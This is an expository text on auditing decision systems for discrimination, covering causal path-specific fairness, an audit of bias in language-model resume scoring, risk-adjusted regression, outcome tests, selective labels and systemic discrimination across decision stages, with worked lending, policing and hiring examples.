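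Most path-specific criteria require the effect along an unfair route to be zero but don't restrict the size of the effect along a fair one. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, add that an allowed effect on the prediction should equal the effect on the real outcome along the same route. Suppose a clean payment history raises the repayment rate by 10 percentage points, and the share of people with a clean history differs by 20 points between the groups. Payment history then accounts for a 2-point difference in repayment. If the model raises its predicted repayment rate by 15 points for a clean history, it creates a 3-point difference in predictions, and business necessity justifies only two of those points.

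If no route falls under business necessity, this rule requires equal average predictions for the groups (statistical parity). If every route does, the rule leads to predictive parity, in which people with the same prediction have the same average outcome in both groups. Other choices fall between these two. The rule is only useful if the outcome is a fair benchmark. Repayment may be one, but if the outcome is an employer's past hiring decisions, a model could satisfy the rule by reproducing past discrimination along the allowed routes.

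A fair score can lead to an unfair decision. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) imagine a company that used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men. It trains a model on these decisions, and the model correctly gives each woman a score of 0.49 and each man 0.51. If the company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires every man and no women. The cutoff widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

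They therefore distinguish two versions of business necessity. Both let an allowed route affect the score as much as it affects the real outcome. The strong version also allows any difference that the cutoff adds along that route, while the weak version requires this difference to be zero. The weak version is demanding because almost any cutoff will affect the groups differently. A company could meet it by hiring women with a probability of 49% and men with a probability of 51%, but few companies would want to hire at random. A lender faces the same choice when it turns a score into grades.

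Plečko and Bareinboim also applied their test to COMPAS, a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. Race had no statistically significant direct effect on recorded reoffending, but it did have one on the tool's score. Applying a 50% cutoff to the score had marked effects of its own along the direct, indirect and spurious paths. The direct effect on the score is evidence against it if the data included everything relevant, although records of reoffending depend partly on whom the police arrest.

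These methods compare two groups, which is awkward for a continuous attribute such as age. Comparing applicants aged 25 and 65 could show no difference even if a lender favored those aged 45. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, use rates of change instead. If each extra year of age adds 0.8 years of credit history, and each year of credit history adds 3 points to a score, then each extra year of age adds 2.4 points through credit history. They require this product to be zero at every age if the path is unfair, and each link to match the corresponding link in the real world if the path is fair. It may be impossible for a predictor to meet both requirements, so their algorithm lets the user trade one off against the other.

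### Resume screening by language models

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, used path-specific effects to audit AI models that score resumes. They generated 60,884 synthetic resumes for five occupations, drawing on American survey and census data so that gender, race, age, education and experience were related realistically. Four language models scored the resumes as text and four vision-language models scored them as images, with and without a photo, on a scale from 0 to 100. (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite took part in both tests.)

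Yu and colleagues treated education and years of experience as qualifications, which business necessity might cover, and names and home states as proxies. Since the effect through one set of variables can depend on the values of the other, they calculated each effect in both possible orders and took the average. Five occupations, three formats, two protected attributes and four models per format gave 120 cases:

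| Statistically significant pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the resume had no explicit demographic information | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects in opposite directions, with no significant total effect | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through names and addresses only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

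An audit of average scores would have passed the six cases in the second row. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

The 49 direct effects are harder to interpret. A model that sees only a resume can respond to gender only through something in the resume, and the analysis already counts names, addresses, education and experience as indirect routes. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models infer gender from details such as names and then use it directly, but by their own definitions, a response to a name is an effect through a proxy. A likelier explanation is that they merged the categories of variables with many values. If they held only a coarse version of each name fixed, the rest of its influence would appear in the direct effect, just as differences in score remain within a coarse risk tier. The direct and proxy effects together would then measure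 the models' response to gender cues better than either alone.

The study has other limits. The models were small or are now old, such as Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o, so the counts are weak evidence about the systems employers could buy in late 2026. The first names on the resumes depended only on gender and age, so they didn't signal race. The study also had no ground truth to check its method against. Yu and colleagues suggest building a known bias into a model and checking whether their method finds it, but they haven't done so yet. They also acknowledge that others might classify the variables differently. For example, someone who thinks women have less experience partly because employers discriminated against them might not count the whole effect through experience as fair.

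### Is race a cause?

All these methods start by changing a person's group and following the consequences. Critics doubt that this makes sense for race. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a blog post, argues that switching race while everything else stays the same treats race as skin color and misses how society constructs it. Path-specific methods let other characteristics change, but as an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) observes, the analyst still switches race at the top of the diagram and follows the effects down from there. If living in a segregated neighborhood is part of what it means to be Black in a particular city, zip code isn't an effect of race, and the diagram shouldn't have an arrow from race to zip code.

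Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes a broader objection, which would apply even if someone could manipulate race. Discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", meaning that calling an act discriminatory both describes and judges it, so a causal estimate alone can't detect discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann argues that we also need an account of the social practices that make up racial categories, and a moral theory of what is fair given those categories.

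One reply, from Greiner and Rubin, is to study perceived race instead. A researcher can't change an applicant's race but can change the name on a job application, and so change what the employer believes about the applicant's race. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), many consider such experiments the gold standard for detecting discrimination, and American law also relies on a causal notion of discrimination. Studying perceived race works well for a loan officer's final decision, but it leaves out how race affected the applicant's life before the officer saw the file.

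Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether the effect of perceived race is the same as disparate treatment. One difficulty is that perceptions of race and behavior may not be separable. A police officer may see the same gesture as nervous in a white man and threatening in a Black man. An analysis that controls for how threatening the officer found the gesture would then remove part of the effect of race.

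An audit of a grading model can avoid some of this dispute. Kilbertus and colleagues separate race from its proxies partly because a proxy is easier to change. The auditor finds 6 points by re-running the model with other zip codes, and that result holds for the model whether or not race is a cause. The objection is stronger against treating the other 6 points as a neutral difference in qualifications. If lenders refused B's members ordinary credit for years, a worse payment history may be part of how society has treated the group. The causal diagram doesn't show whether the lender may still rely on that history, which is a moral and legal question, as Kohler-Hausmann's argument implies.

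### Can causal fairness make decisions worse?

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, object to using these criteria to design decisions. They imagine a college that admits a fixed share of its applicants and wants both more graduates and more students from an underrepresented group. They prove that, under mild conditions and for almost every possible population, if an admissions policy satisfies path-specific fairness, some other policy would give the college more of both. They prove the same for several other causal criteria.

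In a college admissions example, a strict version of path-specific fairness prevents the college from using test scores at all. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect test scores, and the college considers this route unfair. Among applicants of the same race with the same score, the share admitted must therefore stay the same if their race changes along this route. Suppose the college admits every top scorer in one group. With the other group's opportunities, those applicants might have had any score, so the college must also admit everyone in the other group, whatever their score. By the same reasoning, it must then admit everyone in the first group too. Since it has a limited number of places, it can satisfy the criterion only by giving every applicant the same chance. If the file also included age, and age were unrelated to race, the college could admit students by age but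 still not by test score.

The result doesn't undermine measuring path-specific effects in an audit, because an auditor can report that 6 points run through zip code without requiring the lender to equalize anything applicant by applicant. The proof also considers only decision makers who want some mix of graduates and diversity. Someone who thinks rewarding access to test preparation is wrong in itself might accept fewer graduates, and Nilforoshan and colleagues don't show that this person is mistaken.

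The lottery result doesn't apply to some versions of path-specific fairness that require equality only within broader categories of applicants, although the policies these versions allow are usually still worse by both aims. It also fails if changing race would shift every applicant's score by the same amount, because the college could then satisfy the criterion by setting cutoffs for the two groups that differ by that amount. Chiappa and Gillam's correction has this form in the example with the 6-point penalty. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform shifts to be rare for test scores. They may be more common in a lender's scoring formula, and an auditor with access to the model can check for them.

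## What can replace the system's own grade as the basis of comparison?

An auditor who traces six points of a gap to zip codes still needs evidence on repayment to know whether people in those zip codes repay less often. A gap that remains among applicants equally likely to repay would be an unwarranted disparity, meaning a difference in treatment between people from different groups who have the same true risk, need or qualification.

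The basis of comparison should be something the audited system has little influence over. A borrower's repayments to other lenders are better than the lender's own grade, and a blood test is better than a hospital's risk tier. Few benchmarks are completely independent of the system, though, and several of the methods below address this.

### Risk-adjusted regression

Jung and colleagues propose a method that they call risk-adjusted regression. It has three steps:

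1. Estimate each person's risk from all the information on file.
2. Compare the groups' decision rates, controlling for this estimate and nothing else.
3. Check how far errors in the estimate could change the result.

They applied it to New York police stops, asking whom officers frisked for weapons. With x for everything recorded before the frisk, the first two steps are:

μ = P(weapon found if frisked | race, x)

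log odds of a frisk = θ<sub>race</sub> + g(μ)

Here g is a flexible function of risk, and θ is the gap between groups at equal risk. A recorded factor affects the comparison only to the extent that it predicts weapons. Suppose "furtive movements" greatly raise the chance of a frisk but hardly raise the chance of finding a weapon. An ordinary regression would adjust for the whole increase, whereas this one adjusts for almost none of it. The method avoids included-variable bias without requiring the auditor to decide which factors are legitimate.

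Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the odds of a frisk were 0.79 for white people and 1.33 for Black people, a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio depended heavily on the controls:

| Controls | Black, relative to white | Hispanic, relative to white |
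|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Every recorded factor | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The risk-adjusted ratios are higher than the raw ones because the white people whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed: an estimated 2.7% had a weapon, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people stopped. Risk also had surprisingly little to do with who got frisked. Officers frisked more than 40% even of the people least likely to have a weapon.

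To test the method, Jung and colleagues simulated ten million stops in which officers ignored race but responded to the recorded factors as real officers had. The true odds ratios at equal risk were 1.6 for Black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people. In a sample of 100,000 stops, the regression with every control found almost no gap, which was the correct result for testing whether officers used race itself. Risk-adjusted regression nearly recovered the true ratios.

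A single figure can hide a gap that reverses between risk levels. Officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people among those at low risk, but less often among those at high risk. Which group fared worse therefore depends on how the auditor weights the risk levels, and Jung and colleagues know of no legal rule for choosing the weights.

### Errors in the risk estimate

Officers find weapons only on people they frisk, so the model has to learn from those people and estimate the risk of everyone else. If officers frisked people who gave suspicious answers that the file doesn't record, the model will overestimate the risk of the people they didn't frisk.

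A later version of the study, *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions* by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, handles this by letting each person's true risk differ from the estimate, as long as the differences average no more than ε. In each group, the average risk of the people officers frisked must also match the share found to have weapons. An algorithm then searches for the largest and smallest gaps these conditions allow.

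To find a realistic ε, the researchers simulated severe confounding, which produced an average error of 0.7 percentage points. That is large compared with the average risk of 1.7%. The citywide results held up better against an error this large than the results for separate groups of precincts. In precincts where at least 97% of stops involved non-white people, such an error could mean that the true gap ran in the opposite direction or was about ten times as large as the estimate.

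The method also assumes that risk is the only legitimate reason for the decision. That assumption fits frisks, because the law allows them only for officers' safety. In other settings the auditor may have to add other factors, such as whether a stop took place near a school, and each one can bring back some included-variable bias.

The risk estimate also needs information that the system's grade doesn't contain. If strong applicants at the first lender always repay and weak ones never do, an auditor who estimates risk from the grade alone gets an 83% chance of repayment for High and 23% for Low. Controlling for these estimates is the same as controlling for the grades, so it makes the officer's 12-point gap disappear.

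If she also uses group membership, the estimates for High are 82% in A and 86% in B, and those for Low are 11% in A and 31% in B. Nobody in A then has the same estimated risk as anybody in B, so the gap she finds depends on the form of the regression. A regression that is linear in estimated risk gives a gap of 12 points, but one that only separates people above 50% from those below gives zero. She needs data that predict repayment within a grade, such as bank statements.

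Researchers disagree about whether the risk model should include race. Jung and colleagues allow it because leaving out a protected attribute can distort the estimates, as when a model ignores gender even though women reoffend less often than men with similar records. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, warn that including race can hide a decision maker's use of race as a shortcut for risk. An auditor can run the model both ways, as Jung and colleagues did in the later version. In New York, Black and Hispanic people still had higher frisk rates at every level of risk when the model left out race.

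### Outcome tests and infra-marginality

The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at the results of decisions instead of the decisions themselves. If a bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard, the ones it approves should repay more often than white borrowers. This outcome test requires no list of the factors the bank considered.

But the outcome test compares groups' average outcomes, while a difference in standards shows up in borderline cases. Jung and colleagues imagine white applicants who have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants who have either a 99% or a 50% chance. If a bank approves everyone above 90%, 95% of its white borrowers and 99% of its Black borrowers will repay. The outcome test then suggests a double standard even though the bank used one threshold, a problem called infra-marginality.

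The outcome test can also miss a double standard. Suppose half the applicants in group A have a 99% chance of repaying and half have an 85% chance, while in group B half have a 92% chance and half have an 85% chance. The bank requires at least an 80% chance from applicants in A and a 90% chance from those in B. It approves everyone in A, and 92% of them repay. In B it approves only the better half, and 92% of them repay too. The outcome test finds no difference, even though the bank approved every A applicant with an 85% chance of repaying and rejected every B applicant with the same chance.

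One response is to estimate the thresholds directly. The threshold test, which Simoiu and colleagues developed in 2017 for police searches, fits a distribution of risk and a threshold for each group. Jung and colleagues point out that the test's results depend partly on the assumed shape of the distributions, because the data alone can't determine the thresholds.

Auditors can also check whether the outcome test agrees with a simple comparison of decision rates. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel prove that at least one of the two tests must be right if the groups' risk distributions meet a certain condition. If a bank approves Black applicants less often, and those it approves repay more often, both tests indicate discrimination against Black applicants. If the condition also holds, the bank must be applying a stricter standard to them.

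The condition is that the ratio of Black to white applicants only rises or only falls as the chance of repayment increases. Jung and colleagues' example violates it. If 50% of the white applicants and 40% of the Black applicants are in the safer category, the fair bank approves a smaller share of Black applicants, and those it approves repay more often than the approved white applicants. Both tests therefore wrongly indicate discrimination. The ratio of Black to white applicants is 1.2 at a 50% chance of repayment, zero at 95%, and infinite at 99%, where all the applicants are Black. Real distributions are usually smoother than this, but an auditor should check that hers meet the condition before relying on agreement between the two tests.

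### Returns on loans

Because lenders can charge riskier borrowers more, an audit can avoid part of the problem by comparing how profitable loans are. If a lender prices risk accurately and wants the same expected return from everyone, its loans should be equally profitable across groups even when default rates differ. Coots and colleagues used this version of the outcome test on 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online lender made in 2019. They measured the annualized internal rate of return, which is the yearly discount rate at which the present value of the repayments equals the amount lent.

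| Borrowers | Annual return |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Women | 9.1% |
| Men | 8.3% |

On this measure, the lender's pricing favored Black borrowers and men. Black borrowers paid less interest than their default rate would have implied, though not necessarily less than other borrowers paid. This is the opposite of the usual worry that algorithms overcharge Black borrowers.

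The likely cause is that the lender's model doesn't use race or gender. Suppose that among people with identical files, 10% of white borrowers and 14% of Black borrowers default, perhaps because white borrowers can more often turn to family for money. If one borrower in ten is Black, a model that doesn't use race will predict 10.4% for everybody, so it will underprice loans to Black borrowers and slightly overprice loans to white ones. Similarly, a model that doesn't use gender will overprice loans to women if they default less often than men with identical files.

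The lender withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same inputs. Their model underestimated defaults by Black borrowers and slightly overestimated defaults by women. They also compared borrowers whom the lender had charged the same interest rate. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. The lender's own model therefore probably made similar errors.

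This lender seeks higher returns on riskier loans, so equal returns aren't quite the right benchmark, and infra-marginality is still a problem, though a milder one. But Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, so their loans should have earned slightly higher returns, and they actually earned lower ones. Shopping around didn't explain the gaps either, because the pattern was the same when the researchers estimated what returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer.

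Adding race and gender to the model would have corrected the errors. The researchers estimated that it would also have cut the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. American lenders cannot legally add these variables, because doing so would be disparate treatment.

The study shows mispricing relative to default, which is narrower than showing that the lender treated Black applicants well. A lender could refuse a random share of Black applicants and price the remaining loans accurately, and the returns would look fair. The researchers also had to infer race from names and addresses, which may understate the gaps. Three-year loans from 2019 were also still running during the pandemic. If the pandemic reduced Black borrowers' incomes more than other borrowers', part of the lower return came from a shock no model could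 have predicted.

### When to hold the score fixed

The check on interest rates compares people who share a variable that the lender produced, which much of the earlier discussion warned against. It is sound here because the outcome is repayment, not approval, so the comparison tests the grade instead of the step after it. For the first lender, B's applicants are more likely to repay than A's at each grade, which shows that the model grades B's applicants lower than their repayment warrants.

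The best-known audit of this kind is *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). American hospitals used a commercial risk score that excluded race to choose patients for a program of extra care. At the score where the program enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Comparing the enrollment of Black and white patients with equal scores would have shown little wrong.

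The model predicted the cost of care about equally well for both groups. But hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost. The researchers estimated that removing this gap in illness would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also worked with the developer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which made the gap 84% smaller.

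Even illness isn't a fully independent benchmark, because the record includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients saw doctors less often, the study understated the gap. The researchers also compared test results such as blood sugar, which don't depend on a diagnosis, though a doctor still has to order the test.

An auditor doing this should use the exact score if she can get it, since the groups' scores may differ within a tier. Even then, a score can pass the test and still be unfair. Suppose a lender scores each applicant by the average repayment rate in their zip code and ignores everything else about them. The score is accurate on average in both groups if repayment within a zip code doesn't differ by group. But if most members of group B live in zip codes with low averages, the lender will refuse reliable B applicants whom it could have identified from their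 bank statements.

### Outcomes that only some people have

Lenders learn whether applicants repay only if they approve the loans, and courts learn whether defendants reoffend before trial only if they release them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

It can be severe. Take the fair reviewer, who relies on bank statements the auditor hasn't seen and approves 90% of strong applicants and 10% of weak ones. She estimates the chance of repayment for each group and grade from the loans he approved:

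| | Repaid, among approved | Would repay, among all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, High | 98% | 82% |
| Group B, High | 98% | 86% |
| Group A, Low | 53% | 11% |
| Group B, Low | 80% | 31% |

If she applied the first column to everyone, she would conclude that 77% of A's applicants and 86% of B's would repay, when in fact half of each group would. She would then think B deserved more approvals than A, and might accuse the reviewer, who approves half of each group, of bias against B.

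The officer who follows the grade doesn't cause this problem. Within a grade, he approves strong and weak applicants at the same rate, so the repayment rate among his borrowers also holds for all applicants with that grade. In general, the auditor needs to assume that, among people with the same recorded facts, the decision is unrelated to what the outcome would have been. Limits like those in the New York study show how much it matters if this assumption is only roughly true.

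Better data can make the assumption unnecessary. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. Records from other lenders may cover some refused applicants, although those who found a loan elsewhere are probably safer than the rest.

### Decisions that change the outcome

Sometimes the decision affects the outcome the system was predicting. A high interest rate makes default more likely, and bail makes defendants more likely to return to court.

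This can mislead even a test based on profit. Suppose a lender charges group A 10% on one-year loans, and 4% of them default. It charges equally reliable people in group B 20%, and 14% of them default because their payments are higher. If the lender loses the whole loan in a default, it earns 0.96 × 1.10 − 1, or 5.6%, on A and 0.86 × 1.20 − 1, or 3.2%, on B. The lower return on B makes the pricing look generous to B, although B was charged twice the interest rate. To rule this out, an auditor needs evidence on how price affects default, such as data from a period when the lender varied its rates at random.

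Coston, Mishler and colleagues address a similar problem in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2020). They recommend judging a risk tool by what would have happened under a fixed baseline decision, such as no intervention, rather than by what did happen.

Suppose that in each of two groups, 100 patients would end up in the hospital without extra care, and a tool flags 80 of them. Its counterfactual false negative rate, the share of these patients it misses, is 20% in both groups. Nurses then visit 50 of the flagged patients in group A but only 10 in group B, and each visit prevents a hospital stay. The records show 50 hospital stays in A and 90 in B, and in each group 20 of those stays are by unflagged patients. The tool therefore appears to miss 40% in A and 22% in B. An auditor using these figures would conclude that it works worse for A, but the rates differ only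 because A received more help.

To estimate the counterfactual rates from records, she has to know every factor that influenced both who got a visit and who would have needed the hospital. Every kind of patient must also have had some chance of getting no visit. Like the similar conditions for selective labels, these fail if nurses acted on something the file doesn't show.

### Judges assigned by chance

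Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found a way to weaken these conditions when cases are assigned more or less at random among people who make the same kind of decision. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), they studied New York City judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Some judges are stricter than others, but they see similar defendants.

Suppose that in group A, 15% of the people released by a judge with a 60% release rate commit misconduct, such as a new offense, and 20% of those released by a judge with an 80% release rate do. Extending the line through these two points to an imaginary judge who releases everyone gives 25%, an estimate of the average risk in the whole group. If misconduct in group B is 15% at a release rate of 55% and 20% at a rate of 70%, the same method gives an estimated average risk of 30%.

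An auditor can now examine the judge who releases 80% of A and 70% of B. Misconduct among the people this judge releases is 20% in both groups, so an outcome test finds nothing. For every 100 defendants in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 80 | 70 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 16 | 14 |
| Would commit misconduct if released (estimate) | 25 | 30 |
| Release rate among those who would | 64% | 47% |
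| Release rate among those who would not | 85% | 80% |

With μ for the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct, the unwarranted disparity is:

(1 − μ) × (gap among those who would not) + μ × (gap among those who would)

If the groups are the same size, μ is 27.5% and the result is 8.6 points. The difference in average risk therefore accounts for only 1.4 points of the 10-point gap in release rates.

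The auditor uses only group averages, so she doesn't need to know who is dangerous or what the judge saw. The weak point is the imaginary judge who releases everyone. No real judge does this, so the estimate depends on how the auditor extends the line beyond the data. If B's true risk were 35% instead of 30%, the unwarranted disparity would be 6.6 points.

In New York, Arnold and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants was unwarranted in this sense. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) applied the approach to a machine learning model that made release recommendations without using race. The model recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, which was 77% of the total gap. *Building Nondiscriminatory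 Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) used the same random assignment to correct such models, and the corrected versions also predicted misconduct more accurately.

### Equal risk or equal outcomes?

Grossman and colleagues argue that this measure, like any based on error rates, is unsuitable for detecting disparate impact. They imagine a judge who sees 100 defendants from each of two groups. Each defendant has either a 10% or a 40% chance of violating the terms of release, and the judge can tell which. The first group has 30 high-risk defendants and the second has 40. The judge detains every high-risk defendant and releases everyone else.

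This judge treats people of equal risk identically. But of the 81 people in the first group who wouldn't violate the terms, the judge releases 63, or 78%. In the second group, the judge releases 54 of the 78 such people, or 69%. Arnold and colleagues' formula gives an unwarranted disparity of about 9 points, nearly the whole 10-point gap in release rates. To reduce this disparity, the judge would have to detain some low-risk people or release some high-risk ones.

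This is another case of infra-marginality. Arnold and colleagues compare people by what they would go on to do, which no judge can know in advance. Risk-adjusted regression compares people by how likely they were to do it, given the available information. Risk-adjusted regression is therefore a fairer test of a single decision maker who has to work with that information.

The objection is weaker for a whole system, because the system often determines what information is available. Suppose the first lender now approves everyone graded High and nobody graded Low, and the grade is all that anyone knows about an applicant. Every High applicant has a better than even chance of repaying and no Low applicant does, so an auditor who compares people by estimated risk will see one threshold applied to everyone. Yet the lender approves 90% of strong applicants in A and only 60% in B. If the grade is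 less accurate for B because the lender developed it mostly on applicants from A, that is a fault in the system, and a comparison by estimated risk won't reveal it.

An auditor of a whole system therefore has good reason to report both figures. If the gap at equal outcomes is the only large one, she should find out why the information separates strong from weak applicants less well in one group, and whether the institution could collect better information at a reasonable cost.

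### A better policy as the benchmark

Grossman and colleagues also describe a method that compares the system with an alternative policy. The auditor estimates everyone's risk, designs a policy that applies the same risk threshold to everyone, and checks whether it would achieve the same goal with a smaller gap between groups. This corresponds to the last stage of a disparate-impact case, in which the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative was available.

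They tried it on about 1.5 million police stops in California in 2022. Officers chose to search 20% of the Black people they stopped, 15% of the Hispanic people and 9% of the white people. The differences in search rates persisted among people equally likely to be carrying contraband. The researchers also found threshold policies that would have turned up more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial gaps.

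The benchmark's value depends on whether the policy is practical. An officer at the roadside can't run a complex model before each search, so Grossman and colleagues suggest limiting the comparison to rules that officers could apply in the moment. A bank or tax agency that already uses software doesn't have this limitation. The risk estimates also came from people whom officers had searched, so the selective labels problem applies to these policies too. The researchers present the results as suggestive, not as proof that any police agency broke the law.

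## How is discrimination measured when a decision has several stages?

Comparing people at equal risk can show that a system treats two groups differently without good reason, but not which stage is responsible. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) gives a method for splitting that difference into the part due to the last decision and the part due to earlier ones.

### Total, direct and systemic discrimination

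In a draft of the article, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) start from an initial qualification q, which people have before the first decision under study. The last decision maker sees a file s, which includes the results of the earlier stages. Let h(A, s) be the chance that this person hires a member of group A with file s. Direct discrimination is the difference in treatment between people with the same file:

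direct(s) = h(A, s) − h(B, s)

Total discrimination is the difference between people with the same initial qualification:

total = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s | A, q) × h(A, s) − Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s | B, q) × h(B, s)

Systemic discrimination is what remains of the total after subtracting average direct discrimination. If the average uses group A's files, this comes to:

systemic = Σ<sub>s</sub> [P(s | A, q) − P(s | B, q)] × h(B, s)

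Unlike the total disparity, total discrimination holds q equal.

Suppose a screener reads resumes and rates each applicant High or Low, and a manager then decides whom to hire. Among applicants with equally good resumes, the screener gives a High to 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The manager hires 50% of High applicants and 10% of Low ones, whatever their group. He therefore hires 34% of A and 26% of B. The table compares him with a second manager who hires only 40% of B's High applicants:

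| | Treats equal ratings equally | Hires fewer High applicants from B |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, A and B | 34% and 26% | 34% and 22% |
| Total discrimination | 8 | 12 |
| Average direct discrimination | 0 | 6 |
| Systemic discrimination | 8 | 6 |

For the second manager, averaging over B's ratings instead would give 4 points of direct and 8 of systemic discrimination.

The arithmetic is the same as in an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, but the part of the gap that ratings "explain" counts as discrimination here, because the applicants were equally qualified before the screener rated them.

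A manager who knows that the screener underrates B could try to correct for it. If the first manager hired 23% of B's Low applicants instead of 10%, he would hire 34% of each group, and total discrimination would be zero. But an auditor who controlled for ratings would find a 13-point preference for B among Low applicants, and might accuse him of discriminating against A.

Such a correction is possible only for some kinds of systemic discrimination. Bohren and colleagues distinguish cases in which equally productive people have different files from cases in which earlier discrimination made people differ in productivity, for example by denying some of them training. Even in the first kind of case, one group's files may be less informative rather than too negative, and the manager can't fix that by adding points.

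One experiment measured direct and systemic discrimination in an online labor market where men and women performed equally well. Recruiters chose between pairs of workers. Then 501 hiring managers each considered one worker, and saw that worker's test score only if a recruiter had chosen the worker. Recruiters chose men 28 percentage points more often than women, so managers were less likely to see women's scores. Among workers with high scores, managers hired men 24 points more often. Direct discrimination accounted for 15 of those points, and the other 9 were systemic, because strong workers were hurt when their scores were missing. Among workers with low scores, the systemic part favored women by 4 points, since a missing score can help a weak worker, but this difference was not statistically significant.

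### Choosing the initial qualification

Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, defines discrimination as different treatment of "ostensibly 'equal' agents" and notes that researchers often have to specify in what ways people should be equal. The answer can reverse a finding. Bohren and colleagues imagine a nurse who writes up a patient's medical history and a doctor who then decides whether to recommend screening for colorectal cancer. Three economists study the doctor's recommendations:

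| What the economist holds equal | How often doctors recommend screening for white patients, compared with Black patients |
|---|---|
| The nurse's notes and what the patient tells the doctor | Somewhat less often |
| What the patient tells the nurse and the doctor | Slightly more often |
| Whether the patient has cancer | Much more often |

In the example, nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious language, and the doctor corrects for only part of this difference. Black patients with cancer are also less likely to know about cancer in their families, because earlier generations had less contact with doctors. All three results are correct, but only the first is about the doctor alone.

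Most economists have taken the first approach, which suits a claim of disparate treatment. Arnold and colleagues' bail studies take the third. Bohren and colleagues consider it close to the legal concept of disparate impact, but Grossman and colleagues disagree.

The sociologists Mario Small and Devah Pager, whose criticism Onuchic discusses, argue that economists overlook discrimination that results from organizational rules and laws. According to Bohren and colleagues, most sociological studies in effect include every earlier decision in society and control for no differences between groups. The whole gap between groups then counts as discrimination, including any part that comes from differences that discrimination did not cause.

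The researcher's choice also decides some moral questions. Suppose women choose jobs with flexible hours partly because of how they were raised. The effect of that job choice on pay counts as systemic discrimination if the researcher includes the job choice in the system, but not if the researcher treats it as part of the initial qualification.

In *Griggs*, comparing applicants with equal diplomas shows no discrimination. An earlier version of the article, by Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), instead compares applicants with equal ability to do the job, and all of the discrimination it finds is systemic. It makes sense for an audit of a single institution to start from what people bring to its first decision, since the institution is responsible for everything after that.

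### The iterated audit

An ordinary audit experiment with matched applications measures direct discrimination at one stage. Bohren and colleagues' iterated audit extends this to two or more stages:

1. Send matched applications to the first stage and measure how often each group succeeds.
2. Work out how success or failure changes an applicant's file.
3. Send the second stage every version of the file, under names from both groups.
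4. Use the first two steps to calculate how many members of each group would have each version, and the third to calculate how the second stage would treat them.

Adding up the direct discrimination at each stage would not give the same result, because a gap at the first stage affects the final decision only if the second stage uses the first stage's output. In the hiring example, the screener creates a 20-percentage-point gap in High ratings. A High rating raises the chance of a job by 40 percentage points, so the resulting gap in hiring is 0.20 × 0.40, or 8 percentage points. That gap would be zero if the manager ignored the ratings.

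When the file is something too complicated for this, such as a letter, researchers can skip the separate steps. They produce files as the first stage would write them for each group, then show these files to the second stage under different names.

### How a first job affects the second

Bohren and colleagues used the step-by-step version to study entry-level sales jobs at five American automotive companies. They sent about 1,000 applications from fictitious people with distinctively white or Black names, half of them with one earlier job in the industry. The employers called back:

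| | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One earlier job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

An audit of experienced applicants alone would have found only the 4-point gap. But Black applicants also find it harder to get the first job that would give them experience, which raised the callback rate by 9.5 points overall.

To estimate how often callbacks lead to jobs, the researchers surveyed 107 hiring managers in the industry, who estimated that 55% of callbacks lead to an offer for people without experience and 71% for people with it. The researchers also counted local job openings. In a town with eight openings, the median, total discrimination in the second round was nearly double direct discrimination, so nearly half of the total was systemic.

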